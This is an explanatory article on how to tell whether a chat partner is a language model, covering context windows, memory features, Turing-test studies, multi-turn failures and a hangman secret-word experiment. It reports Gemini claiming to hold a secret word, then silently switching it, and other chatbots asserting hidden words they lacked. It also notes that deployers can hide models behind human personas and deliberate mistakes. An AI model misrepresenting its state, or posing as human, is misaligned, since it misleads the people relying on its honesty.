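# Signs that a conversation partner is a language model: memory, consistency and self-knowledge

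## How a language model takes part in a conversation

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a passage of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Other software picks one piece, adds it to the passage and runs the program again. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, and so may an account with a human name on a forum or a dating site. Several features of language models could reveal that one is writing an account's messages. A model works on a limited stretch of text and usually keeps no private record from one reply to the next. Software picks its words partly at random, and its descriptions of its own workings are unreliable.

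A *signature* is a feature of a conversation that appears more often when the partner is a language model than when it is a person. The comparison is necessary because people also forget, contradict themselves and make up reasons for what they did.

### One reply, from question to answer

The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) follows one question, "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", through the whole process. After a user types the question into a chat window, software first assembles the text that the model will work on. This text begins with the *system prompt*, a set of instructions from whoever deploys the model, which the user normally doesn't see. The textbook's example is an instruction to give concise and correct answers, while Claude's actual system prompt is thousands of tokens long. Any earlier messages in the conversation come next,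 followed by the new question, and markers show where each part begins.

The software next cuts this string into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number. English tokens are mostly whole words, but German ones tend to be smaller. The German title of one Einstein paper has 12 words and takes 27 tokens. The model then turns each number into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the sequence through the layers of a neural network. The network's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, determine the probability it gives to every token that could come next. After the question about Darwin's book, "Charles" should have a high probability.

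The software then chooses the next token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A plain random draw would produce "all" 44% of the time, though a setting called *temperature* can make the more likely tokens come up more or less often. If "all" is drawn, the software appends it and runs the network again on the longer text, and this time "the" gets 0.77. The process repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the reply.

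In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe the network as computing P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. The tokens w₁ … wₙ are the only input specific to the conversation, so a fact about the user that is not in them cannot affect the next token.

### Attention and fixed weights

*Attention* is the part of the network that connects a token with what came before it. At each position, the network scores the current token and every earlier one for relevance, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and combines information from those positions according to the shares. It does this many times in parallel in each layer, and training determines what counts as relevant. Some of the resulting links are easy to interpret. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "as she got some expert opinions on the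 damage to her home", one attention unit connects "her" to "she". Other units connect the object of a verb to the verb.

When a user names a sister in the first message and writes only "she" in the tenth, attention is what lets the model use the sister's name in its reply. Attention works only over text inside the *context window*, the largest amount of text, in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* puts this limit at a million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for the others.

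Nothing in this process changes the weights. A model can learn a user's nickname or a made-up word and use it correctly for an hour, but as Jurafsky and Martin point out, only the context and the network's temporary activity have changed, and what the model learned is lost when the conversation ends. Fixed weights also mean that a model's knowledge can become outdated. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model that has no web access, cannot find out the date, and finished training before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. It would name France, the 2018 winners, as the reigning champions.

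On the second turn, the software sends the model the whole conversation again, including the first message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's developer interface as "stateless", meaning that each request carries the full history. (An optional feature, still in beta, stores the history on Anthropic's side for a short time.) Software can also save intermediate results to avoid repeating the arithmetic, but these are computed from the same tokens and weights, so they hold no extra facts about the conversation.

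A model therefore receives its earlier replies as text in a transcript, in the same form as the user's messages. A developer can also write a reply, label it as Claude's and send it as part of the history, and the next answer will continue from it. Anthropic has restricted this on its newest models. Its *Preserved thinking* describes a rule that stops developers from editing the text around a stored piece of the model's reasoning partway through a conversation.

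### How a text predictor becomes a chat partner

A language model that has been through only its first stage of training is poor at conversation. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a user asked a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it responded with a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That response is a reasonable continuation of a list of exercises, but it doesn't answer the user. *Instruction tuning*, in the broad sense, is the later training that makes a model follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Developers train the model on many instructions paired with good responses, and then usually on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better.

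This training changes the weights and accounts for much of the manner that people associate with chatbots, such as politeness and readiness to help with anything. But that manner belongs to the assistant character, and a deployer can use the system prompt to ask for a different one. Such a *persona prompt* usually describes a human. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chat system is best understood as playing whatever role its prompt and the conversation so far have set up. On that view, a helpful tone is weak evidence about a partner whose instructions the other person has not seen.

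Before they answer, recent models also write a *reasoning trace*, which is text for the model's own use, produced token by token like the reply. OpenAI (2025) published the format for its gpt-oss models, with an example in which the user asks for 2 + 2. The model first writes a note saying that this is simple arithmetic and it should give the answer, then writes "2 + 2 = 4" in a separate channel meant for the user. When the user then asks about 9 / 2, the software drops the note and, from the first turn, sends back only the question and answer. The model therefore doesn't have any of its working from the first turn when it responds to the second.

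Newer models can see their reasoning from earlier turns, so older accounts of what models lack can be misleading. According to OpenAI's current guide, the GPT-5.6 family sees this reasoning by default, while earlier models do not. Anthropic made the same change with Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Neither company's products show users the raw reasoning, though Anthropic's show at most a summary.

### The model and the product around it

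"Language model" can mean the network alone or the whole system that a person talks to. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, credits Shanahan with this distinction but admits he will usually ignore it. Ignoring it does little harm for most purposes, but a lot for anyone looking for signs that a conversation partner is a language model, because ordinary software fixes many well-known weaknesses of the network alone.

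A network with fixed weights has no clock, so unless it is given the date, it can only guess the year from its training text. OpenAI's format for gpt-oss includes the current date in the system message, and a model given that line can't be identified by asking it what day it is. A model that can call a search engine no longer makes the World Cup mistake, and one with a calculator makes fewer arithmetic slips. A conversation that outgrows the context window can continue if software replaces its older parts with a summary, which Anthropic offers as a service, although the summary may omit details.

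Such software is called a *scaffold*, which is anything that surrounds a model and supplies memory, tools, delays or extra instructions. The search results and the summary reach the model as more tokens in its context, so the core process is unchanged and the formula above still holds. A scaffold does change how the system looks from outside, and a person talking to a stranger usually doesn't know which scaffold, if any, is in place.

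### What makes a sign count as evidence

How much should a suspicious moment change someone's mind? The standard answer is Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(sign given model) / P(sign given human)

The prior odds are the odds that the partner is a model before the sign appears, and the posterior odds are the odds after it appears. The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. A feature is a signature if its ratio is above 1, and a strong one if the ratio is far above 1.

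In an invented example, a woman mentions early in a chat that she is allergic to walnuts, and half an hour later her partner recommends a walnut cake. Suppose models make this kind of mistake in 30% of such chats and people in 10%, a ratio of 3. If she had thought a model and a person equally likely, the mistake raises the odds that her partner is a model from 1:1 to 3:1, and the probability from 50% to 75%. But if she is on a site where only one account in a hundred is a model, the odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%, so her partner is still almost certainly a person.

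The human rate matters just as much. If people made the blunder in 25% of chats, the ratio would fall to 1.2, and the probability would reach only 55% even from equal odds. If people made it in 0.5% of chats, the ratio would be 60, and the probability would be 98% from equal odds but still only 38% on the site where models are rare. How bizarre the failure looks matters only as a rough guide to how rarely people make it.

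The absence of a sign is also evidence, though often weak evidence. In the first version of the example, a model has a 70% chance of remembering the allergy and a person has a 90% chance, so a partner who remembers it lowers an even chance that they are a model to 44%. The ratios for several signs can be multiplied together only if the signs are independent once we know whether the partner is a model or a person. Memory lapses are not independent in this way, because a person who forgets one thing is more likely to forget the next.

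People are mistaken for machines fairly often. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had participants talk for five minutes with a person or a program. Participants judged people to be human only 67% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4. As a sign that the partner was GPT-4 rather than a person, the verdict "machine" therefore had a likelihood ratio of 46 to 33, or about 1.4.

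### Two kinds of test, and two kinds of judge

Jones and Bergen ran a *two-party* test, in which the judge talks with one partner and decides what it is. The original design has three parties. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. He then replaced one player with a machine. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the modern *three-party* version, in which the judge has a split screen with a person on one side and a model on the other. The judge knows that there is one of each and must pick the person after five minutes, or fifteen in a repeat of the study. The *win rate* is the share of games in which the judge picks the machine, so a machine that judges cannot tell from a person scores 50%.

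The three-party rules make the prior odds exactly even and give the judge a live sample of how a person responds to the same questions. If both partners forget the allergy, the forgetting doesn't help the judge tell them apart. In a two-party test, the judge has to guess the prior odds and estimate from experience how often people forget such things. Rapaport holds that ordinary people still serve as an implicit control there. That seems right, but the control depends on how accurately the judge can estimate how often strangers lose track of a conversation.

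Turing pointed out that the woman in his parlour game can tell the interrogator that she is the woman and not to listen to the other player, but that this "will avail nothing" because the man can write the same. Similarly, when a machine is instructed to pass as human, a conversation partner's insistence on being human is almost no evidence, because a human and the machine are about equally likely to insist on it (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

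Judges also differ in how actively they test their partner. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's contrast between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". Someone who chats, or who reads a conversation between other people, sees only the signs that happen to appear. A prober can choose questions that people and models are expected to answer differently, and can follow up on an odd reply.

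Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, compared judges who had talked with their partner with people who only read the transcripts. They gave 500 transcripts from an earlier two-party test to 109 students, each of whom read 50. The original judges had been right 64.8% of the time, while the readers were right 48.6% of the time, no better than chance. The two groups also differed in how they were recruited, since the judges came through social media and the readers were undergraduates who took part for course credit. Still, the readers did about as well as the judges on real people and on ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and did worse only on the GPT models, so carelessness among the students is unlikely to explain the gap. The models tested are now old, but being able to ask the next question is an advantage with newer models too.

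### Turing on deliberate mistakes

In 1950, Turing expected questioners to use arithmetic to test whether they were talking to a machine. In a specimen dialogue, a questioner asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after a pause of about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he considers the objection that a machine's "deadly accuracy" would unmask it. He replies that a machine programmed for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes".

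Turing suggested that a digital computer could pass for an analogue calculating device, whose answers are slightly imprecise, by picking at random from several approximate answers. Asked for the value of pi, it might choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a probability of 0.55 for 3.14 and smaller probabilities for the rest. A language model likewise generates each token by drawing from a probability distribution over possible tokens.

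Speed and accuracy are unreliable signs of a language model when the deployer wants to hide it. A scaffold can delay a reply by 30 seconds, and a persona prompt can include an instruction to spell badly. The model's choice of mistakes might still reveal it. Turing wrote that a fault in the machine would probably show up as "an unsuitable decision as to what sort of a mistake to make".

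## What a model remembers within and between conversations

People and language models both forget what their partners have told them, but for different reasons. Within one conversation, a fact is usually still in the text the model receives, so a lapse usually means the model used it poorly. In a later conversation, the model doesn't have the fact unless other software saved it and supplied it again.

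### When a conversation outgrows the context window

When a conversation grows longer than the context window, the simplest software drops the oldest messages. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, a developer guide from 2025, describes this as a rolling "first in, first out" system. ChatGPT usually does the same without notice, according to AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)*, a guide from a company that sells a ChatGPT browser extension. The user can still scroll through the whole thread, but the model no longer receives the oldest messages.

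Other software summarises the old messages instead. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, the Claude app also keeps the full history so that Claude can refer back to it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, written for developers, gives another reason to summarise: response quality falls as a conversation grows.

Cutting and summarising cause different kinds of forgetting. Natangelo (2025) points out in *The Narrative Continuity Test* that cutting removes the oldest text first, regardless of relevance. A man might open a long chat by saying that his father has just died. Two and a half hours later, his partner might ask what his father is doing for Christmas, yet still remember a remark about parking from an hour earlier. Very few people would forget the death and remember the parking. A good summary would keep the death and drop the parking, which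 is much closer to how people forget, so this sign becomes weaker as the software improves.

### How long a chat would have to be

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English, which AI Toolbox repeats, is that 75 words take about 100 tokens. A minute of talk is therefore about 200 tokens and an hour about 12,000. Both speakers' words count towards the total, but because the speakers take turns, a conversation uses tokens at about the same rate as one person talking.

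Window sizes depend on the product. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists 27,000 tokens for free ChatGPT accounts, and AI Toolbox reports 54,000 for quick answers on the Plus plan. The newest Claude models have a million-token limit both in the Claude app and for developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's strongest models.

| Where the model runs | Context window (tokens) | Hours of talk that would fill it |
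|---|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT | 27,000 | 2¼ |
| ChatGPT Plus, quick answers | 54,000 | 4½ |
| Older Claude models, paid app | 200,000 | about 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, paid app | 1,000,000 | about 83 |
| GPT-6 Astra, developer interface | 1,050,000 | about 88 |

These figures are too high, because the conversation shares the window with other text. In free ChatGPT, system instructions, saved memories and the model's own working take up so much room that, by OpenAI's estimate, about 12 pages are left for the user's input. At 500 words a page, that is 40 minutes of talk. Someone who chats with free ChatGPT for an evening could well see it lose the beginning of the conversation.

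Overflow is much less likely to expose a model that is posing as a person. At speaking pace, a five-minute Turing test produces about 1,000 tokens and a fifteen-minute test about 3,000, and most people type more slowly than they talk. Anyone running fake accounts at scale probably uses a developer interface, where a conversation would have to continue nonstop for days before its earliest messages fell out of the context window.

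However, a deployer can send less than the window allows. Suppose an hour-long chat has 200 messages of 60 tokens each, half of them from the model. Software that resends the whole history sends 6,000 tokens per reply on average, or 600,000 in the hour. If it sends only the last 20 messages, the total is about 120,000. At the price AI Toolbox quotes for GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest current model, this cuts the input cost from 12 cents to about 2.4 cents. A deployer running 10,000 such chats at once would save nearly $1,000 an hour. A partner who reliably forgets everything older than a few minutes is therefore suspicious, even if developers advertise large windows.

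### Facts that are in the window but go to waste

A model can have every relevant message in front of it and still go wrong. The main evidence is *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which took tasks that models do well when everything arrives in one message and gave out the same information a piece at a time. In one task, a school arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He loses 8 an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the conversational version, the user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready, then mentions his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60, and finally the melting. A model that answers as soon as it can will say three hours and have to correct itself after the last message.

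Laban and colleagues split 600 instructions into pieces and gave them to 15 models over several messages, with another model playing the user. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including short computer programs, database queries, arithmetic and summaries of documents, and the researchers ran every conversation ten times. Every model scored lower on every kind of task than when it received the original instruction in one message, by 39% on average. Rewording did not explain the drop, because models that received the same pieces as a list in one message scored 95.1% as well as on the original. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the drop appeared as soon as the information was spread over two messages, so a long conversation was not necessary.

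Laban and colleagues use the ten repeats to separate a model's *aptitude* from its *unreliability*. Aptitude is its 90th-percentile score on a task, roughly how well the model does in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting a task across several messages instead of giving it in one lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, leaving the best and worst runs of the same task about 50 points apart. So the models can often still do a task given in pieces, but whether they succeed on a given run is largely luck. Setting the temperature to zero still left about 30 points of unreliability. A single trial is therefore a poor test of whether a conversation partner is a model, since a model may happen to have a good run.

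The researchers found that conversations went wrong because models answer too early and fill in missing details with assumptions. The models then rely on their own earlier answers, even when those were wrong. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in the middle, and their long-winded replies introduce more assumptions. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their replies were about a third longer.

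Newer models still have the problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same benchmark on five models, scoring them from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. Luna's result is especially relevant because the model is becoming the default for everyone with a free account, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models on questions that require several facts, with software that looked up documents at each turn. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average, and the spread between runs grew by 47%. Without documents, the same models lost 17%.

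### Is it forgetting?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that it isn't. On their account, training rewards helpfulness and penalises evasiveness, so the model makes a sensible guess at what a typical user would want. The simulated user never objects to a wrong guess, and the model treats the silence as agreement. In their version of the experiment, GPT-5.2's score fell from above 90% to 48.5%.

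The paper's best evidence is a comparison of two remedies on GPT-4o-mini. Adding Mem0, a memory system that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them when they seem relevant, raised the score only from 53.6% to 56.5%. Having a second model rewrite the conversation so far as one complete request raised it to 73.9%. If the model had simply lost track of the facts, Mem0 should have helped much more, so the model had the facts but didn't work out what the user wanted done with them.

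Liu and colleagues also claim that larger models and better training cannot close the gap on their own, because users leave out information that the model needs. That doesn't fit the benchmark, where the user has supplied everything by the final message and models do well when they get the same pieces in one list. Three months later, Chen, Wu and Leskovec closed most of the gap with training (*Found in Conversation*, 2026). They first showed five small models examples of replies that wait or ask for a missing detail. Then they trained each model to give the same next-token probabilities when the pieces came one at a time as when they came all at once. Before training, the models' scores had dropped by at least 31% when the pieces were spread over several messages. Afterwards, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance on arithmetic problems. They had 3 to 14 billion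 weights, far fewer than the leading models, but nothing in the method obviously prevents a large developer from using it, so this weakness could disappear with the next release.

Li and colleagues tested how much of the damage comes from the model's own words by editing finished conversations. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages alone and had the model write its last answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027, but many individual results changed. On tasks with a right answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these changes are noise. When the researchers repeated 60 of their most effective single-reply edits twice more, 17 didn't have the same kind of effect every time, even at temperature zero. Still, a model's earlier replies seem to mislead it on some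 tasks and help it on others. Removing them helped with calls to software tools but hurt with programming, where an earlier draft is presumably useful.

A scaffold can hide part of the problem by repeating what the user has said. When Laban and colleagues had every new message restate all the earlier ones, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it scored when it got everything in one message. Handa and Azad found that repetition nearly eliminated the loss for some of their document-search systems.

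In an ordinary chat, the corresponding sign is a partner who makes a guess and sticks to it after later messages contradict it. For example, a woman says she is planning a birthday party, and her partner assumes it is for a child. She later mentions that her grandmother is turning 80, but the partner keeps recommending bouncy castles. None of these experiments gave people the same tasks split up in the same way, so there is no human rate for comparison. An attentive adult would probably solve the problem about Jay's snowballs if it arrived over five text messages, though a distracted one might well answer "three hours" without reading the rest.

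### Who said it first

A transcript marks which party wrote each message, which could help a model identify its own words. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) used a method from research on human memory to test whether models can tell words they made up from words they were given. *Reality monitoring* is the ability to tell whether a memory comes from something perceived or imagined. Sometimes the model received a pair of words and had to copy out the second. At other times it received only the first word and had to make up a partner for it. Later it had to say where each second word had come from.

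When asked about the source immediately, all six models recognised their own words every time. Their accuracy on the user's words ranged from 48% to 100%, depending on the model and the set-up. In a second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about the source. Accuracy fell to 66% for the user's words and 48% for their own, where guessing would give 50%.

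The models mistook their own words for the user's more often than the reverse. Without feedback, they correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, crediting the user with the rest. One version of Google's Gemma 3 model credited the user with every one of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. The test's design may have contributed to this. The model has to copy out the user's words, so both kinds of word appear in its replies, and it can tell them apart only by checking whether a word also appears in a message from the user. Telling the models after each answer whether they were right didn't help much, because they improved on their own words but got worse on the user's, ending at about 57% on both.

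In conversation, a model with this weakness would say "you told me you have two brothers" when it had made the brothers up itself. Ranjan and colleagues warn that such a model will treat its own mistakes as facts that the user supplied. That would also help to explain why models in the piecemeal tasks rely so heavily on their earlier answers. But people make the same error. In earlier research with similar word pairs, they often mistook words they had only imagined for words they had seen. The paper uses these human results as a qualitative guide and does not compare the rates directly, so it is unknown how well this sign distinguishes models from people. The six models tested were also open ones of modest size, and the leading models may do better.

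### Remembering too well

A partner can also attract suspicion by remembering too much. As long as the conversation fits in the context window, all of it is in the model's input, so a remark about parking from fifty minutes ago is as available as the news of a death. A number that a user asks the model to think of is not in the input unless the model writes it down. Human memory, as Natangelo summarises the research, strengthens what is emotionally or otherwise important and lets the rest fade. People seldom repeat a stranger's throwaway remark word for word an hour later unaided.

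In a typed chat, though, people can scroll up and copy the remark, so repeating it exactly is weaker evidence of a model. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model reproduces the remark exactly in 80% of cases. If 5% of people could do so from memory on a phone call, the likelihood ratio would be 16. If half of people in a typed chat would scroll up and copy it, the ratio would be 1.6.

A model may fail to recall text exactly even when that text is still in its window. In one condition of the word-pair experiments, the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 miscopied 63% of the words it had just received, while the standard 27-billion-weight version miscopied none. The exact wording may also be lost once software has replaced the early part of a chat with a summary. Exact recall is also among the easiest signs of memory to hide, because a persona prompt can tell the model to be vague about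 small things. Excellent recall of trivia on a phone call is therefore a reason to suspect a model, but ordinary vagueness is very weak evidence that the caller is human.

### Why a new conversation starts from nothing

A conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so the model has no information about a person it talked with for two hours yesterday unless software supplies it.

People forget names, dates and who recommended which film, but someone who has talked with a stranger for two hours nearly always remembers the next day that they talked. If an account behaves as though the conversation never happened, the likelihood ratio in favor of a language model could be very high. The main competing explanation is that more than one person uses the account. Customer service staff change shifts, and some companies employ people to write messages on behalf of others. Someone who is chatting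 with thirty people on a dating site may also have lost track.

Forgetting between conversations is a less reliable sign because it is also the easiest gap to fill. Two hours of talk is 24,000 tokens. An hour a day for a month is 360,000, which fits in a million-token context window. A deployer willing to pay for the tokens can save every transcript and include them all at the start of the next conversation, without any special memory system.

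### What commercial memory systems keep

Most products save notes instead. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two mechanisms. First, as a user chats, Claude saves notes, sorted by topic, on subjects such as the user's job, projects, preferred style and the people in their life. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation should start from the new date. Users can also tell Claude to remember something, and can read, correct or delete the notes. Second, on paid plans, Claude can search past chats for relevant passages, and the search appears on screen as a separate step.

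OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* similarly distinguishes saved memories, which are details a user has asked ChatGPT to keep, from information ChatGPT draws from past chats. A user who once mentioned liking Thai food might get a Thai suggestion when asking about lunch. ChatGPT does not remember every detail of past chats, according to the page.

In both products, software puts the notes back into the prompt, which Natangelo calls "retrieval, not retention". This can fail if the software never saves a fact, doesn't fetch it when it matters, or fetches an old version or a note about somebody else. It can also fail if the model receives the right note but doesn't use it, as can happen with anything else in its context.

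### Missing episodes

A note typically records a fact but not the conversation in which it came up. A model may know that a user is vegetarian but have no record of the hour they spent arguing about it. People more often remember the argument and forget what the other person eats. Someone who suspects that their partner is a model can therefore ask about the conversation as well as the fact. This works less well on systems that can search old chats, because the model can retrieve the argument.

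Deleting a conversation with Claude doesn't delete the notes that came from it, and OpenAI gives a similar warning about saved memories in ChatGPT. An assistant may therefore still have information about a user's divorce after the user deletes the chat about it.

Company policy creates other gaps. By default, Claude does not save notes about sensitive topics such as a user's health, religion, politics or ethnicity unless the user turns on a setting. It never saves some things, including criminal history and immigration status, even on request. A food allergy presumably counts as health information, so under the default settings Claude might remember the name of a user's manager and how the user likes reports laid out, but not the user's allergy. People tend to remember the allergy and forget the layout, because illness and danger are more memorable than formatting. This gap would be a strong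 sign of a language model, but it occurs in commercial assistants, whose users already know what they are talking to. The operator of a fake account has no reason to adopt Anthropic's privacy rules.

### Stale facts and mixed-up people

A saved note can go out of date. If a user moves from Leeds to Bristol and the software doesn't pick this up, the next conversation will start with a note that they live in Leeds. If the note has no date, the model may treat a fact from two years ago like one from last week. Delays in updating can cause the same error for a shorter time. A few organisations still use an older version of Claude's memory that rebuilds its summary every 24 hours, so what a user mentions in the morning may be missing from a new chat in the afternoon.

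People also rely on outdated facts, usually because nobody has told them the news. The mistake suggests a language model only if the partner had heard the news, and how strongly it does so depends on what the news was. Many people would forget that an acquaintance had moved to Bristol, but far fewer would ask how a friend's husband was a week after hearing about his funeral.

These products can mix people up because they attach memory to an account. If a couple share one ChatGPT login, notes about both of them go into the same store, and the husband may get advice meant for his wife's knee. In Claude, a chat inside one project doesn't draw on notes from another, but this separates pieces of work, not people. Mix-ups can also happen when an operator runs one persona in hundreds of conversations. The software has to fetch the right notes for each person, and a single error attributes one person's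 children, job or home town to another.

People confuse their acquaintances too, particularly when they meet many at once, but they probably mix up those who resemble each other, such as two nurses or two women called Anna. A faulty database lookup can mix up people who aren't alike. If a partner confuses two people whose lives have nothing in common, a software fault becomes a better explanation, although a person could make the same mistake by pasting a message into the wrong chat window.

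It is hard to say how often any of this happens. The companies' help pages describe what their memory systems should do but give no error rates. Benchmarks such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval measure how well systems recall facts over many sessions, but a system's score is little help in telling it from a person unless we know how well people do under the same conditions.

### The Narrative Continuity Test

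Natangelo, an oncologist at the University of Milan, thinks such benchmarks miss the larger question of whether a system remains the same conversation partner over time. He proposes a Narrative Continuity Test to judge this, with five requirements that a system must meet together. It must keep important facts across sessions and bring them up when they matter, hold on to its goals, notice and correct its own errors, keep its views and manner of speaking stable, and stay in its role. The paper defines what a test should look for but gives no procedure, pass mark or results.

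Two of its examples concern memory. In one, a user mentions a food allergy in the first session and asks for help with meal planning in the fifth. A system passes if it takes the allergy into account without a reminder. In the other, the system has a saved note that the user has favism, an inherited condition in which certain drugs can destroy red blood cells. The user describes a urinary infection, and the system suggests aspirin, which carries a warning for people with favism. When the user objects, the system suggests nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic with the same kind of warning.

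Natangelo writes that current systems fail the allergy probe, but he reports no experiment testing any of them. He also claims that scaling cannot fix the problem, because a model that starts from its input text every time has no lasting state in which to keep priorities. He is right about the model, but his conclusion is much less secure, because software outside the model can keep a list of facts that must always be in the prompt, and a dozen lines about allergies and medical conditions would take up almost none of it. Whether this would count as real continuity is a reasonable philosophical question, but to the user, a partner who brings up the allergy every time behaves the same whether the fact was stored in a brain or in a file.

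The test also lacks a human score, which it would need to help tell people from models. It requires something like the conduct of a careful doctor, and many people would fall short of that with someone they had met five times. Forgetting a medical condition once, such as a guest's nut allergy, is ordinary. The favism example is more promising because the error recurs immediately after a correction. A person who has just heard "I told you, I can't take that" will usually be more careful with the next suggestion, whereas models in the piecemeal experiments often kept their first assumptions after the user had supplied the missing facts. Nobody has yet measured how often people and models repeat a mistake right after a correction, but they may well differ more in this than in forgetting generally.

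## Secrets a model is asked to keep in mind

In Hangman, the host thinks of a word, draws a blank for each letter, and fills in the letters that the other player guesses correctly. A human host remembers the word. A language model can say that it has thought of one, but the word is not in the visible conversation, so the model won't have it when the first guess arrives unless other software stores it.

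*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) records a game in which Google's Gemini 3 switched its secret word. Gemini displays a summary of its reasoning, and in the first turn the summary gave the word as GALAXY. The reply itself said only that the model had a word in mind, and showed six blanks. The user then asked whether the word contained an A. GALAXY has two, but Gemini answered that there was none, and the new summary gave the word as JUNGLE. The model had received the six blanks and the question without its earlier reasoning, and came up with another six-letter word. JUNGLE fitted both replies, so someone who saw only those had no reason to object.

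Twenty questions works the same way. Suppose a model says it is thinking of an animal, and has answered that the animal is bigger than a dog, eats plants and lives in Africa. The user then asks whether it has stripes. Nothing in the transcript favours a zebra over a giraffe, so the model might give "yes" a probability of 40%, and random sampling determines the answer. After a "yes" the animal is probably a zebra, and after a "no" it might be a giraffe. When the user gives up, the model can name any animal that fits its answers.

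ChatGPT (running GPT-5.1) and Claude (running Sonnet 4.5) also claimed to have thought of a word and answered the question about the letter A. When the researchers challenged them, all three products admitted they had no stored word. But the challenge was leading, because it asked the model to be completely honest and to admit it didn't have the word if it couldn't see it. Gemini's change from GALAXY to JUNGLE is much better evidence than the admissions.

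### The impossibility argument

Baldelli and colleagues argue that this failure is unavoidable for a certain kind of system. They define a *public-only chat agent* as one whose replies depend only on the conversation that the user can see:

yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the user's latest message, Hₜ₋₁ is everything both sides wrote before it, and π gives the probability of each possible reply yₜ. The agent may choose its reply at random, but the probabilities must be the same whenever the visible text is the same.

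The agent plays a game with a secret s, and once s is known, the rules determine the correct reply to every message. *Hidden-state consistency* means that every reply is correct for a single fixed secret. *Public underdetermination* means that the visible conversation also fits at least one other secret until the rules of the game narrow the possibilities to one. A host who reveals the word early fails this second condition. According to the theorem, no public-only chat agent can guarantee both conditions.

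The proof starts at a point in the game where at least two secrets are still possible. In the Gemini game, these include JUNGLE and SYSTEM after the guess of A. Some question must distinguish the two words, and the letter J does, because the host should say yes if the word is JUNGLE and no if it is SYSTEM. But the visible conversation is identical in both cases, so the agent says yes with the same probability, p, in both. It is wrong with probability 1 − p if the word is JUNGLE and p if it is SYSTEM. These probabilities add up to one, so they can't both be zero, even if the agent chooses its answer at random.

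### A host that always picks the same word

The theorem is too strong as worded, because a host that plays PLANET in every game satisfies both definitions without any memory. It can arrive at the same word on every turn, and its replies depend only on the visible conversation. Those replies always match PLANET, so the host is consistent. After guesses of D, A and T, the player sees blanks with an A in third place and a T in sixth. QUAINT also fits, so the secret is still underdetermined.

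The proof fails for this host because it depends on a second case, in which the conversation is the same but the secret is QUAINT, and that case never occurs with this host. The proof's last lines conclude only that consistency must fail "for some secret", whereas the definition requires consistency with one secret.

The argument does work if two games can have the same transcript so far but different secrets, because a host without private state must then risk a wrong answer in at least one of them. This can happen when people play, since a host thinking of JUNGLE and a host thinking of SYSTEM can both say "ready" and draw six blanks.

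A language model could in principle get around the problem with a less obvious version of the PLANET trick. Attention connects a token only with earlier ones, so the network's activity at the words "I've thought of a word" is the same each time the software reruns the conversation, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the network selects a particular word at that point, later replies could use it through attention, even though the word never appears in the text. The word could differ between games because it would depend on the exact phrasing of the model's opening reply. The theorem doesn't rule this out, so only experiments can show whether models do it.

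### Asking several copies of the same conversation

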